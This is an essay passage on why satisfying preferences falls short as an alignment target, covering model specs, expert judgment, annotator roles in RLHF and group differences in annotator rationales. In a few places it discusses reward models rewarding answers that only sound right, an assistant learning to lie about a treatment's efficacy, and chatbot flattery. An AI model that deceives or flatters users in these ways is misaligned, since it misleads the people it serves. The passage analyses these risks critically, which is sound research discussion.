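*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that counting preferences can't settle these disputes. It criticises the assumption that an AI system is aligned if it satisfies people's preferences. According to the paper, people construct their preferences by evaluating the options against several values, weighing those values against each other where they can, and then choosing. Utility theory explains how to act consistently on the resulting preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. Likewise, a reward model can fit cruel preferences as easily as kind ones.

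Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences must be justified by norms suited to the system's role, such as what makes a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. On their account, annotators already apply norms, because developers usually ask them which response is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would enjoy. Their choices are therefore evidence of what the norms require, and the system should follow the norms.

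The two kinds of question can have different answers. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but they may still think it shouldn't do so, all things considered. A pairwise label doesn't show which question an annotator was answering, but a reason such as "more fun to read" often does.

Kazeev and Phan agree that preferences are the wrong target, but they distrust negotiation. Negotiators with bad values may agree on bad norms, and the procedure will make those norms look legitimate. They propose, as a non-negotiable minimum, that AI systems should be competent within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. But someone has to define that minimum too, and critics can object that it reflects a particular culture. The minimum also leaves open most questions about length and politeness, because many responses of different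 lengths and tones are accurate, honest and lawful.

### Four possible standards

A developer can write the standard down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The strongest argument for such a document, made in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is that explicit rules give outsiders something concrete to examine and improve. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to contested prompts and explained their rankings. They agreed about 80 percent of the time with a model that ranked the same responses by the Spec. The model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have raised the figure.

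Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that people's answers suggested, deferred others, and rejected some as wrong in principle or not feasible. It had a serious argument for not simply following the public, because participants judged single conversations and had no reason to consider risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But the company still decided which of the public's reasons counted. A harder case would be a specification that required a chatbot to recommend its maker's products, because an annotator who rejected an answer for being an advertisement would then count as biased.

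The case for expert judgment is strongest where people can't check an answer themselves. Kazeev and Phan argue that non-experts then rely on fluency, confidence and length, so training rewards answers that only sound right. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the response with the most errors. Another user dismissed accurate answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

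Experts are less useful when people disagree about what an answer should include. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains criteria that participants in OpenAI's study wrote or rated for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for an answer limited to economics, and others for a discussion of gender equality. An economist could check claims about household income but would have no special authority on whether to mention equality.

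The user's purpose is often the best guide to length, since extra text is padding only if it doesn't help this user with this task. It also lets us test an answer by its results. Kazeev and Phan would judge a business plan by whether the business turns out to be viable, rather than by whether a rater likes the plan. But purpose can't be the only standard. In another CoVal prompt, a manager says women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued, and the answer that best serves that purpose would help the manager discriminate.

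An assistant judged only by results would learn to lie when lying helps the user. For example, it might exaggerate how well a treatment works to persuade a patient to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on how an assistant may pursue the user's goal, and do not let good results outweigh it.

Developers could instead ask what annotators would endorse on reflection, so that nobody else has to overrule them. People who learn that they chose an answer only for its length will often change their minds, which makes the bias a mistake by their own standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution but point out that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Someone whose preferences have adapted in this way may still endorse them, however long they reflect.

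*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, and that these preferences have several layers, so it is unclear which layer should have authority. After years of flattery from chatbots, an annotator might sincerely endorse flattery. Wilson and Schooler's jam study suggested that more thought does not always improve a judgment.

### What a developer may do with a bad reason

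None of these standards works well in every case, and the choice between them depends partly on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. Under *evidence*, they inform the designers about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they decide on the public's behalf, and the designers have reason to comply even if they disagree.

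Coyne focuses mainly on labels, but the roles have consequences for reasons too. For example, an annotator might reject a response as "too blunt" when the developer thinks bluntness shouldn't count.

| Annotator's role | What the developer may do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Discard the label | The annotator did not judge as the designers would |
| Evidence about facts | Discount the label | Bluntness is no sign of error, though the response may still be wrong |
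| Evidence about a community | Keep the label | It records that one member dislikes bluntness |
| Authority | Respect the label | The decision belonged to the annotators |

A panel asked to judge harmfulness has authority only if its verdict rests on a reasonable view of what harmfulness is. Coyne also thinks annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public, and probably only if the designers consent. Arena's volunteers are not such a sample, so a developer who reverses their votes against refusals doesn't override a public decision, but the developer still needs a standard for judging those votes wrong.

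Many projects assign annotators a role without saying so, but InstructGPT's researchers said they were training the model on their own preferences. They used 75 percent agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators, which fits the extension model. But they also told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator couldn't tell from that instruction whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view. If annotators resolved this differently, their reasons would not be comparable.

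HelpSteer's guidelines also fit the extension model, because they set out which considerations should come first. Developers are entitled to set these priorities, but they can't cite the resulting reasons as independent evidence of what people value. Coyne warns that a company may present its annotators as independent while controlling their judgments, and so appear to share responsibility that it still bears alone.

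Coyne recommends different roles for annotators on different questions. Extension is appropriate for tone, because no fact settles the matter and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Annotators should provide evidence on questions about a medication dose or a community's sense of what is offensive. Authority is appropriate for deciding whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

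The election example is the most disputable because the question has a true answer. Kazeev and Phan distinguish between leaving something out and stating a falsehood, which suggests a compromise in which a representative panel might be entitled to choose silence but not a false answer.

If developers followed Coyne's advice, stated reasons would show them something labels don't, which is the question each annotator was answering. A developer could then treat "wrong dose" as evidence and overrule "too blunt". The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give tone relative to accuracy. Coyne says the same three models apply to that decision, but this leaves open who should make it.

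### When groups give different reasons

If annotators provide evidence or exercise authority, it matters whose reasons a developer collects. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) analysed annotations from 744 Black, Latino and white people, with each group divided into those under 36 and those over 37. The annotators judged whether short texts were positive or negative, or answered common-sense questions, and marked the words that supported their choice.

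The groups marked different words even when all six had chosen the same label. White annotators' selections overlapped most with those of other groups, and young Black annotators' selections overlapped least on both sets of positive and negative texts. Only one person from each group judged each item, so some of the apparent differences between groups may be differences between individuals.

The team then estimated which words 16 language models had relied on. For the positive and negative texts, these words generally best matched those marked by older and white annotators. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's reasons well, and the gaps between groups were no smaller in larger models. Overlap averaged 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the typical gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. The gaps were small on the common-sense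 questions. None of the models wrote rationales, and the two methods for estimating which words mattered often disagree, so the result may not apply to generative reward models.

A judge rewarded for matching human reasons may learn mostly one group's reasons, and its accuracy on labels may not show this.

Two annotators can give different reasons that are both good. For example, one question asked where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer was a bus depot. One annotator might mark "people standing" as the reason and another "a line outside", and neither would be wrong. A developer who treated the less common choice as an error would mistake a reasonable difference for bias.

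People can also give the same reason and mean different things by it. In the PRISM survey, 49 percent asked for truthfulness, but some of them meant cited sources, some meant expert consensus, and some wanted unpopular claims. Two annotators could therefore both write "more truthful" and prefer opposite responses.

Combining such reasons into one standard leaves out some people's views. Hitzig and colleagues reduced an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt to at most four that were highly rated and compatible, and they acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. The full lists include the minority's criteria, but some of these contradict the majority's, and a response meant to satisfy them all would be far too long.
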